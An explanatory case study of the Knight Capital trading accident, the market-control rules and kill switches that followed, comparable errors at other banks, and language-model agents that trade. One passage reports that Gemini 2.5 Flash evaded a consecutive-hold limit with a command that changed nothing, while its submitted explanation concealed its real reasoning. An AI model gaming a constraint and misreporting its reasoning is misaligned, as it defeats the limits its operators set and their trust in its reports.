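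The executives' worry was reasonable, though, because Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. If a false alarm had shut it down, its customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere at short notice. A market maker that cannot send orders also cannot sell what it holds, so it is exposed to price changes until it can trade again.

The exchange operator Bats said a technical problem at one exchange could also cause false alarms at others, because firms would move their trading there and the sudden increase could trip kill switches. Bats supported the idea of a switch but warned the SEC about exchanges setting up their own without coordination, Gulf News reported.

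Stopping made financial sense for Knight itself. The accident cost as much as the firm's revenue from more than 160 days of market making, so a check that wrongly closed that business for one day every year would have been worthwhile if it prevented one such accident in 160 years. This comparison leaves out lost customers and the cost to the rest of the market. Schapiro had that wider cost in mind when she objected to a remark at the roundtable that stopping is a "commercial" decision for each firm.

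False alarms cause less disruption when checks are narrow. If the order-quantity check is triggered by mistake, it holds up the rest of one customer's order, while a firm-wide kill switch holds up all of the firm's orders. The Futures Industry Association similarly argued, in comments to the futures regulator, the CFTC, that firms should use localised checks to stop malfunctioning systems and keep kill switches as a last resort for extreme events.

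Pre-trade checks also slow down orders. Most of the trading firms that had built their own systems told the Chicago Fed that they applied fewer checks to some strategies for this reason. Yet two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms in the study, and every exchange, had experienced at least one runaway algorithm.

### Would a router normally check its own orders?

The finance professor Jayanth Varma thought the SEC was wrong to fault Knight for the lack of controls in SMARS. Well-designed code often tests whether its inputs make sense, such as whether a quantity is negative. But Varma argued that code called only by other code would not normally repeat control checks. For example, once one routine has verified a customer's password, it would be absurd for every later routine to verify it again.

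Varma also suspected that the SEC had a reason to stretch its case. The two failures that Varma considered the largest, in 2003 and 2005, came before the SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. That left a technician's failure to copy the new code to one server. Varma suggested that the SEC might have found it awkward to fine Knight $12 million for that one mistake, and so added a long list of other failings.

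The password comparison fails because a correct password stays correct while the program runs, whereas the number of shares left to buy changes with every trade. Knight's earlier controls had rightly passed the 212 parent orders, and the same tests inside SMARS would have passed them again. The SEC wanted a different test, one that checked whether the orders leaving SMARS still matched the orders that had entered it. No program upstream of SMARS could have made that comparison, because the child orders did not exist until SMARS created them.

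SMARS was also the last program at Knight to handle the orders, so no later program there could reject a bad one. SMARS sent them to exchanges and other venues, which had no reason to refuse a valid order for 100 shares. Knight could not undo most of the trades.

Power Peg's history is the best argument for putting the check in a separate program. The cumulative quantity function was a kind of order-quantity check, but it was part of the code whose orders it limited, and Knight broke it by rearranging that code. A separate program with its own count would have kept working after the change.

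In the Industry Working Group's *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), the letter that followed the accident, exchanges also proposed that firms use drop copies more. These are duplicate trade reports that exchanges send outside the main order path. A firm could compare them with its own records, and would still learn its position if the main path had a fault.

Varma is right that the missing retest was a larger failure than the missed server. The SEC wrote that a rule requiring a retest in 2005 could have revealed the fault. But a retest helps only if somebody remembers the old function exists, and Knight would have had to repeat the test after every later change that might affect Power Peg. An independent check would have limited the damage from this fault and from others nobody had thought to test for.

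Varma also has a point against repeating checks throughout a program, because each one adds code that can go wrong. One firm told the Chicago Fed that it had suffered two runaway algorithms, and that fixing the first had introduced the bug that caused the second. This favours one simple check where orders leave the program over many complicated ones inside it.

The dates matter less than Varma suggests. The SEC criticised what Knight had done in 2003 and 2005, but it charged the firm over the controls it lacked between July 2011 and the accident. During that year, Knight could have added a check on orders leaving SMARS without knowing anything about Power Peg. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated, said in the SEC's press release that brokers should ask what would happen if each component of their systems malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm.

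### What the law required in 2012

Brokers had to comply with most of the market access rule from 14 July 2011, and with the rest from 30 November. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), required controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take the broker or a customer over a pre-set limit on capital or credit. To prevent erroneous orders, the controls also had to reject orders that appeared to be duplicates or that exceeded appropriate limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period. The broker had to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive had to certify that they complied.

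In the terms used above, the rule required a position cap and something close to a rate cap. It did not mention a loss limit, a kill switch or a comparison of parent and child orders. Firms could choose their own limits as long as these were appropriate.

The SEC found that Knight violated both requirements because it had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders and no adequate check for erroneous orders immediately before SMARS sent them to the market.

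The finding on capital limits follows closely from the text of the rule. The finding on erroneous orders takes more interpretation, because the text doesn't specify where in a firm's systems the check must run. Still, the rule required Knight to keep erroneous orders out of the market, and a check that runs before an error arises can't catch it.

The SEC also faulted the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of stating that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error.

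During the accident, Knight lost an average of $12 million, the amount of the penalty, about every 70 seconds, so the penalty probably added little to the lesson the firm had already learned. The SEC also censured Knight and required an outside consultant to review, among other things, the automatic link between firm-wide capital limits and the sending of orders. This was the SEC's first case under the rule, although, as WilmerHale noted, Nasdaq and the Chicago Board Options Exchange had already brought cases against other firms.

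*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (April 2014) gives SEC staff's reading of the rule. A control must reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange, so a system that sends the order and immediately tries to cancel it does not comply. The rule also covers market makers' quotes. Firms must count each order against their capital limits when they submit it, rather than when it trades. By that standard, the position limits of Knight's trading groups were inadequate because they ignored open orders.

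The staff also allowed firms to raise a limit after it blocks orders, if they document their reasons. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also means people can let erroneous orders through, as has happened at other firms.

### Kill switches at the exchanges

The Industry Working Group wanted exchanges to have their own kill switches as a backstop for brokers' controls. The market's circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp price move, had not stopped Knight in time because most prices had not moved far enough.

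The group proposed that each exchange track every member's exposure through the day by adding its long and short positions together. If a firm bought 100 shares at $10 and sold 40 of them, it would have $600 of exposure in that stock. A $400 short position in another stock would bring its total to $1,000. The exchange would send an alert as the firm approached its limit and shut off the firm's trading if it went over. Trading would resume only after an authorised person at the firm had spoken to the exchange. The group wanted limits to be mandatory for all brokers on an exchange.

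Nasdaq made its kill switch optional. The SEC (2014) published the details that February. A firm could set a limit for each identifier under which it sent orders, and Nasdaq would e-mail the firm when its executed orders reached 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the limit. If the firm exceeded the limit, Nasdaq would cancel nearly all its open orders under that identifier and refuse new ones until the firm explained what had happened and why it was safe to resume. Compliance Week reported that BATS already had a kill switch and that the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange planned one.

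The automatic cut-off matters much more than the e-mails. If Knight had set a $100 million limit and all of Power Peg's trades had taken place on one exchange, the position would have grown from half the limit to all of it in about 20 seconds. Nobody could have read the first e-mail, found the fault and fixed it in that time.

An optional switch protects only firms that choose to set a limit, and a firm that has never considered what happens if its router malfunctions may not set one. Nasdaq had offered its members optional pre-trade checks, including limits on their total daily trading, since 2002. An exchange's switch also counts only the trades on that exchange. A firm with a $100 million limit on each of five exchanges could build up $500 million of unwanted stock before all five had cut it off. To avoid this, it would have to divide one overall limit among the exchanges or run its own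 check across all of them.

### Regulation SCI and the brokers it leaves out

The market access rule concerns the orders that a broker sends, but several of Knight's mistakes were in how it tested and installed software. The SEC dealt directly with such matters in Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which it proposed in March 2013 and adopted the following year. It requires organisations that run important market systems to have policies for designing, testing and monitoring them. WilmerHale observed that several of the SEC's findings against Knight resembled the requirements of the proposed regulation, including those on retesting unused code and reviewing installations.

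Regulation SCI would not have covered SMARS, however. It applies mainly to exchanges and other market infrastructure. The only broker-run systems it covers are the larger alternative trading systems, which are private venues where buyers and sellers trade with each other. SMARS sent orders to trading venues but was not one itself.

The SEC twice considered covering more brokers. In September 2012, six weeks after the accident, an SEC official said the planned regulation might extend to large brokers, according to Gulf News. LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025) says that in April 2023 the SEC proposed widening the definition of an "SCI entity" to include more of the important firms in the securities market.

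On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew that proposal and 13 others, listed in Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. The SEC would have to restart the rulemaking process to try again, according to *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers* (Mikkelson and Occhipinto, 2025). The withdrawal left the market access rule as the main federal rule for a router like SMARS. That rule is fairly clear about which orders a broker must block, but it has no specific requirements for installing software or dealing with old code.

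### The European rules and the UK's 2025 review

The European Union went further by requiring every investment firm that uses algorithmic trading to have a kill function. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all trading venues, in an emergency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires exchanges and other venues to set out their members' obligation to operate a kill function.

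To stop Power Peg, a kill switch would have had to block new orders as well as cancel open ones. Power Peg's child orders traded quickly, so probably few were open at any moment, and the loop would have kept sending new ones. Nasdaq's kill switch does block new orders. The European rules separately require pre-trade controls on orders.

Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation on investment firms addresses the failure that Varma considered most serious. It requires a firm to have clear methods for testing an algorithmic trading system before installing it or making a "substantial update". This rule probably would not have led Knight to retest Power Peg in 2005, because moving one function to an earlier point in the code may not have seemed substantial, and Knight believed that nobody would use Power Peg again.

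The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. In August 2025, its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which examined how ten firms that trade with their own money were applying the rules. The FCA found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that failed a check before it left the firm, which is the point where Knight needed a check in 2012.

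The FCA found weaknesses mostly in how firms managed their controls and software. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how the controls worked. Some firms had outdated policies or unclear procedures for testing and installing algorithms. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the ten firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

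The review is encouraging, but it covered only ten firms, and they traded for themselves instead of routing customers' orders as SMARS did. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments and documents, a data request and meetings. It did not report making any algorithm malfunction to test whether the controls would stop it. Knight's 2011 review had also concluded that its controls were adequate, after staff confirmed that each one worked as intended.

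## Trading errors in systems that had limits or could see their positions

Knight's limit on the 33 Account wasn't connected to its orders, so it blocked nothing. Errors at Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and the Chinese broker Everbright Securities are better evidence of how well limits work, because all three had automatic limits on what they sent to the market. Staff at Goldman switched theirs off, a trader at Citigroup clicked past most of the warnings, and Everbright's limit malfunctioned. AI agents have since traded while able to see their own balances, and in February 2026 one of them gave away tokens worth a large sum after misinterpreting a correct balance.

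### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

On 20 August 2013, Goldman sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges in less than an hour. An option is a right to buy or sell shares at a set price, and each of these contracts covered 100 shares. Goldman kept its own offers to trade, called axes, in a program that tried to pair them with customers' orders. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* (2015) explains that an axe was supposed to reach an exchange only as half of such a pair. But Goldman had just installed new software, and the SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned the axes into live orders, all priced at $1 whatever the option was worth.

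Goldman had a price check, but like Knight's, it was weak before the market opened. The SEC found that price bands like those Goldman used during regular hours would have stopped thousands of the orders from leaving the firm.

Goldman also had electronic circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options messages when they exceeded a set rate. They tripped that morning, but an employee in "Mission Control", a unit that monitored the trading systems, repeatedly lifted the blocks before the open and for two minutes after it. Nobody had told Mission Control about the new software, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), and the employee did not get the option traders' authorisation. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) adds that he believed he had the authority and that no one objected. That does not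 explain what he thought had triggered the blocks.

About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the open, exposing Goldman to a potential loss of $500 million. It lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Buying this many contracts at $1 a share could have lost at most $150 million, so Goldman must also have sold options for much less than they were worth. Such trades are easy to recognise as errors, whereas most of Knight's were too close to the market price to cancel. Goldman's staff deserve some credit for halting the faulty orders before the open and starting to cancel them. But Goldman lost a twelfth as much as Knight largely because its prices were more obviously wrong, and its limits had little effect.

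The SEC also found a weakness that played no part that day. Goldman calculated its capital use only every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the total for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders if the total went over its threshold. At Knight's average pace on 1 August 2012, a firm would add $4.4 billion to its gross position in 30 minutes.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

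The trader checked the size of the basket, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down, and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

Citigroup's order form had two types of limit. A trader could override a soft block but not a hard one. Warnings for both appeared in a single pop-up, which listed 711 but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A final box then gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

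| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | | $444 billion |
| Soft blocks | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system could not accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling began | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

This is unusually clear evidence of the value of a limit that a trader can't override. The same person saw both types of warning about the same mistake in the same pop-up. Only the hard blocks stopped any of the basket, and they stopped more than half of it.

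The hard blocks still let $196 billion through, because they applied to each stock separately and were far too high. The limit was $2 billion per stock, while the intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock. Citigroup had no hard block on a basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled every order. London had a soft block on the total, at $100 million, but the data feed was down, so it displayed only a message that the total could not be found.

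Citigroup's trading algorithm spread its orders over the day, which probably contained the damage as much as any limit did. In 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than one percent of the $189 billion it had received but still 24 times the total the trader had meant to sell. Counting filled shares could not have helped, because the order itself was wrong.

The trader eventually noticed the error by checking the position in a risk system at 09:07. The trader expected to be long $1.075 billion but was short $800 million, and the short position was growing rapidly. The trader returned to the order form, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. Unlike Knight's staff, the trader knew what the position should have been and which order to check, and stopped the error in less than four minutes.

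The people Citigroup had assigned to watch for such errors did worse. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. To find out why European share prices were falling, that desk called other trading desks and checked the news. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

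Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised the bank for testing its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Knight's 2011 review had the same weakness. By 13 May, Citigroup had introduced a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The basket limit would stop another $444 billion order, but it would not by itself stop an order for $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup sold.

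### Everbright Securities, August 2013

Four days before Goldman's error, a trading system at Everbright Securities placed orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and 7.27 billion yuan of them traded. The system was for arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between related securities. Everbright had set the size of the transaction at 80 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Glitch rings regulator's alarm bell* (2013), so the orders were almost 300 times the set amount.

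The Chinese securities regulator blamed "program call errors and quota control failure" in a statement quoted by WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. So one part of the system sent orders it should not have sent, and the control meant to cap them failed. The regulator did not explain in the statement how the control failed. If the control shared code or data with the program it was meant to limit, one fault could have disabled both, as happened with Power Peg's count, but this is a guess.

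The exchange's surveillance staff detected the abnormal trades at 11:06 and called senior people at Everbright at 11:07, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* (2013). Those people said either that they were not in the office or that they did not yet know enough. Everbright's later trades show that it learned its position that day. It sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and bet on a fall in the market through index futures. By then, the firm could use what it knew to reduce its exposure, but not to prevent the purchases.

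### Who can lift a limit

A firm can track a figure such as its position without having a rule that acts on it, or it can have a rule that people stop applying when it becomes inconvenient.

| Control | Effect of a breach | Who could get past it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account | None | Nobody needed to | No orders stopped |
| Citigroup's soft blocks | A pop-up | The trader, with one click | No orders stopped |
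| Goldman's message-rate blocks | Messages stopped | Monitoring staff | Staff lifted them repeatedly |
| Citigroup's hard blocks | Orders cancelled | No individual trader | $248 billion stopped |

Taking the decision away from the trader does not solve the problem by itself. A separate monitoring unit controlled Goldman's blocks, as many risk managers would recommend, but it knew less about the new software than the people who had installed it. A safer arrangement would require two people to agree, one who understood the orders and one who had no stake in sending them.

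Firms also have good reasons to change limits. In March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent. This temporary change was defensible at the time, but it had no expiry date and nobody reviewed it for two years. It was still in place on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that the control would have suspended more at the old threshold.

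### Language models trading with their balances in view

The trading systems at these firms followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of its account and decide what to do next. In October 2025, the research company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six such models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies without human intervention. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest's design.

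The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. They could use leverage to take positions much larger than the money they put up. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, its available cash, the value of its account, and the size, entry price and running profit or loss of every position. It could then buy, sell short, hold or close. It received no news and no history of its earlier decisions, and its only goal was to maximize profit.

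The contest ended on 3 November with the following balances, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000. They had far better information about their accounts than SMARS had about Knight's, but that did not ensure that they judged the risk of their positions well. In one of Claude's decisions, which Nof1 published in full, the account was worth $12,296 and held three positions worth $91,219 in total, more than seven times as much. If all three had fallen by 14 percent before being closed, the account would have been wiped out. Claude's written reasoning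 went through the positions one by one without adding up their values, and described "a conservative trading approach".

The models also misread account and price data in simpler ways during development. When Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, some models hesitated or behaved inconsistently. When it listed prices from newest to oldest, several read them in reverse, even though the instructions explained the order. Nof1 fixed both problems by rewriting the prompt.

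In a test version, Nof1 limited a model to three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than the one in the contest, reached the limit, issued a command to set a new trading plan, and went back to holding. Its private reasoning favored holding a fourth time, but the explanation it submitted did not show this. The model got around the limit without anyone lifting it, because the rule counted only consecutive holds, and a command that changed nothing could interrupt the count.

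However, the results are weak evidence of how well language models trade. The contest's first season was a single run of just over a fortnight, in a few cryptocurrencies whose prices tend to move together, and Nof1 warned about the small sample. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same assets with similar leverage. Partway through the contest, when two models had more than doubled their money, random trading did as well as the best of them about 10 percent of the time. The final results also looked no better than chance. According to the podcast Limitless, a model whose name the organisers at first kept secret won all four contests in a later season with $320,000 at stake, so the first season's ranking was not definitive.

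The contest also cannot show how much seeing its balance helps a model, because Nof1 did not run the same models without that information. Most of the losses came from bad bets rather than runaway orders like Knight's, and fees and leverage would have hurt even a trader with perfect records. The most reliable limit was the size of the stake, because Nof1 put $10,000 into each account and no model could add to it.

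### The agent that misread a correct balance

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde about $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana, a social media account, and permission to trade. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave the agent about 52 million tokens, five percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. On 22 February, a user asked for 4 Solana, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all 52 million tokens.

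*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published under the name pashpashpash, explains what happened. The agent's previous session had crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded 200 characters. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It recovered its habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, saw 52 million, and assumed that it had just bought them all.

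The balance was therefore right, and the agent was wrong about where the tokens had come from. Knight's staff had a similar problem with the 33 Account. A subtraction would have prevented the agent's mistake:

tokens just bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

The agent checked only the balance after the purchase, which was roughly 1,400 times too high for what it had spent.

HodlFM (2026) reports another explanation from a user on X, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point by three digits. That would be an unlikely coincidence, because the mistaken amount would have to match everything the agent owned. At the market price HodlFM gives, 52,439 tokens were also worth about $440, well above the $320 requested. Pash's explanation is better, although it depends on Pash's own reading of the agent's logs.

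The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. The agent called it "a quarter million dollars", but at the market price the tokens were worth about $441,000. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, probably because there were too few buyers.

Pash had told the agent to "make no mistakes", but that instruction did not limit its transfers. SolanaFloor reports that Pash deliberately focused more on the agent's personality and motivations than on guardrails. A wallet-enforced cap of $1,000 per transfer, which the agent could not change, would have allowed its usual gifts and blocked this one. The cap would also have worked after the crash because it would not have depended on what the agent remembered.

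Several companies now offer trading agents to ordinary investors. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. Their safeguards differ. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, which helps only if the customer reads the message in time to prevent the next trade. It also keeps the agent in a separate account that the customer funds, so an agent with a wrong record of its holdings cannot spend the customer's other savings.

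## What the case shows about automation, and where readers of it disagree

Readers of the case explain Knight's loss in three main ways. Some blame the router's lack of information about its own trading, some blame its freedom to commit the firm's money, and others blame the way Knight managed its software. There is evidence for all three. We can compare them by changing one fact about 1 August at a time and working out what would have happened.

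### A router without information

Power Peg traded on several venues at once without a working record of what it had already bought or sold. A person filling a 500-share order by hand would have realised that the order was complete long before the hundredth purchase. On this view, nobody should connect a machine to the market unless it has at least the information a human trader would use.

If Knight had given SMARS an accurate running total of its losses and changed nothing else, SMARS would have kept trading. The Power Peg loop tested only whether the order still had shares to fill, and nothing in it compared losses with a limit. The total would have been useless, as was the 33 Account balance displayed on Knight's screens.

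Restoring the count of filled shares would have stopped each loop on time, because the loop already had a stopping rule that depended on that count. SMARS didn't need a general picture of its effect on the market to stop correctly.

People can also use information about a failure to stop an automated system, if they know what to switch off. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes how the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot could not detect that it had hit the wrong target, but its operators found out, quickly regained control and stopped it from firing on more. Senior staff at Knight also saw that something was wrong, but they could not tell which system was responsible.

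### A router without a ceiling

A machine with very little information can still be safe if it can't do much. A household fuse, for example, cuts off the current without identifying the faulty appliance. On this view, Knight was wrong to let one component commit the firm to billions of dollars of stock, no matter what that component kept track of.

Scharre calls the harm a system can do before a person can correct it its "damage potential". For a weapon, this depends partly on how much ammunition it carries, because even a malfunctioning missile battery eventually runs out. Power Peg had no such natural limit. Knight did not have to pay for its purchases until three days later, so a shortage of cash would not have stopped the buying that morning.

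A cap on everything SMARS traded would have had to be high enough for its normal business. Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), puts Knight's trading at $21 billion a day, and SMARS may have carried about a tenth of that. Power Peg traded at least $6.65 billion of stock, roughly the value of the positions it left behind. If Knight had capped SMARS at $3 billion a day, Power Peg, trading at a steady pace, would have reached the cap within about 20 minutes. In the simple model in which the loss grows with the square of the shares traded, Knight would then have lost up to about $94 million.

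That is serious harm, equal to more than a third of Knight's 2011 pre-tax earnings from market making, though the firm could probably have absorbed it without a rescue. SMARS would also have refused genuine customer orders for the rest of the day, because a cap on total trading applies to them as well as to Power Peg's orders.

The $2 million limit on the 33 Account could be 1,500 times tighter because another program had already separated the surplus shares from the customers' shares. A limit that uses more information can generally be tighter without blocking good orders, so Knight needed enough information to set a low limit as well as the limit itself.

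### A badly managed firm

The organisational explanation starts from the fact that all large programs contain defects. Knight's were ordinary, and it was people who left the old code in place, skipped the retest and missed a server. INSEAD Knowledge wrote in 2012 that the story "starts and ends with human error", although it also stressed that the computers worked so fast that people had little time to stop them.

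The best evidence for this explanation is that Knight had two serious trading errors in ten months. The first, in October 2011, came from a different system and had a different immediate cause, so poor control over software and data can account for both errors, but no single defect can. It is harder to show that Knight spent too little on testing and controls, because its budgets for them are not public. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* also warns that a list of missing procedures doesn't explain why people thought they could manage without them.

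If the technician had updated all eight servers, the new code would have replaced Power Peg on every one, and the accident would not have happened on 1 August. But if the new code had then developed a minor fault in September, staff might have restored the old version while customers' orders still carried the reused flag. Power Peg would then have started on all eight servers instead of one.

Better deployment would therefore have prevented this failure, but Knight would still have been exposed to any other fault that made SMARS send too many orders. A thoroughly well-run firm would have dealt with that too, by adding the limits and records that the other two explanations call for. Knight lacked those protections because it was poorly managed, which is why an ordinary defect cost so much.

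### Was it a normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. He called these "normal accidents". A system is prone to them when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody expects or can immediately understand (complex interactions), and when each failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene (tight coupling).

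Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre recounts. A leaking seal led the pumps that cooled the reactor to shut down. Somebody had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, and they took some wrong actions in the meantime.

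Much of this fits Knight, where the loss resulted from the broken count, the reused flag and the missed server together. Perrow also argued that safety measures can cause accidents by adding interactions that nobody foresaw. Knight's rollback is a good example, since engineers keep old versions of software to return to when something goes wrong.

In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman apply the theory to Knight and conclude that inspections and penalties are useful against dishonest firms but not against accidents in complex systems, because a firm under investigation will do the minimum to satisfy the regulator. They would copy aviation, where staff who report their own errors usually avoid punishment and an independent body investigates accidents. They also warn that a rule requiring market makers to quote prices continuously makes firms reluctant to stop trading when they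 suspect a malfunction.

An independent investigation would have answered many of the questions the SEC left open. Anonymous reporting would probably have helped Knight less, because people can report only the errors they notice, and the SEC's findings suggest that nobody had noticed the missed server or the broken count.

Clearfield and colleagues also go too far in describing the main risks to markets as "unpredictable and unpreventable". With the order-quantity check alone, Knight would have lost almost nothing, even if every surprising interaction had still occurred. Perrow's theory explains why something like this was likely to go wrong eventually, but not why it cost $460 million.

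Perrow might not have called Knight's loss a normal accident. According to Min and Borch's *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (2022), he rejected that label for the 2008 financial crisis, which he blamed on wrongdoing and other human actions. Someone could object to the label for Knight on similar grounds, because the law already required the firm to have controls that it lacked.

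Clearfield and Tilcsik later included Knight in a book that finds similar underlying causes behind failures as different as the collapse of Enron and the mix-up at the 2017 Oscars, according to Leading Blog's *Meltdown* (2018). A theory this broad may help people notice dangerous systems, but a broker can't use it to decide which limit to set.

### Can a careful firm do better?

A rival group of researchers studies organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Min and Borch wanted to know whether trading firms could copy these organisations. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions and studied one London firm, Tyler Capital, in detail.

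In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital used to monitor its trading in the United States. Its trading system kept working normally because it ran on a server next to the exchange's computers. The firm also had a slower way to watch its orders, but the head of trading decided that this was not good enough and used the kill switch to stop trading. Knight kept trading even though it could see that its position was large and growing.

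The firm also paid lawyers to simulate a disaster in which several faults combined while its usual monitoring was down. Staff had to relax some of the simulated system's controls to make it misbehave badly enough. The simulation was a much harder test than Knight's 2011 review of its own controls.

Even so, Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch. Under the square model, Knight would have lost about $200 million if it had taken 30 minutes on 1 August. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tyler Capital's orders were behaving normally, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. But they too conclude that good organisation may need extensive automatic controls to back it up.

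Some readers of the case argue that a firm can harm the market by stopping trading, even when stopping is right for the firm. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data ran more than 20 seconds late on average for several stocks. Many firms' systems detected discrepancies between their data sources and stopped trading, as their designers intended. With fewer firms left to buy, prices fell further. Researchers disagree about how much this contributed to the crash.

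Knight's error spread much less. MoneyWeek's *The reign of the machines* reported that the economist Burton Malkiel saw the error as proof of how resilient modern markets are, because other traders willingly took the other side of Knight's orders and prices soon returned to normal. Although the SEC found that some investors got worse prices, Malkiel is largely right about the market, but the quick return to normal prices was also how Knight lost its money.

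### Knight in writing about AI

Scharre's *Army of None* compares Knight's accident, whose damage stayed mostly within one company, to "a runaway gun" and the flash crash to a forest fire. Scharre uses both as warnings about weapons that choose their own targets. An exchange can pause trading when prices move too fast, but war has no such mechanism. Bradford Tousley, an official at the US military research agency DARPA, told Scharre that the analogy was useful but that missiles and ships take minutes or hours to reach their targets, which gives people more time. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare.

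Scharre correctly describes the central fault, which was that the system did not register completed trades and kept ordering more. But his book wrongly dates the accident to 31 July and wrongly says that Knight went bankrupt, which it attributes to Knight having only $365 million in assets. That figure was Knight's cash, and its equity was about four times as much. The book also contradicts itself, saying that Knight lost money on every trade and that some trades made money.

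*Army of None* blames the length of the accident on developers who failed to install a kill switch. But even with one, Knight's staff would have had to work out which system to switch off.

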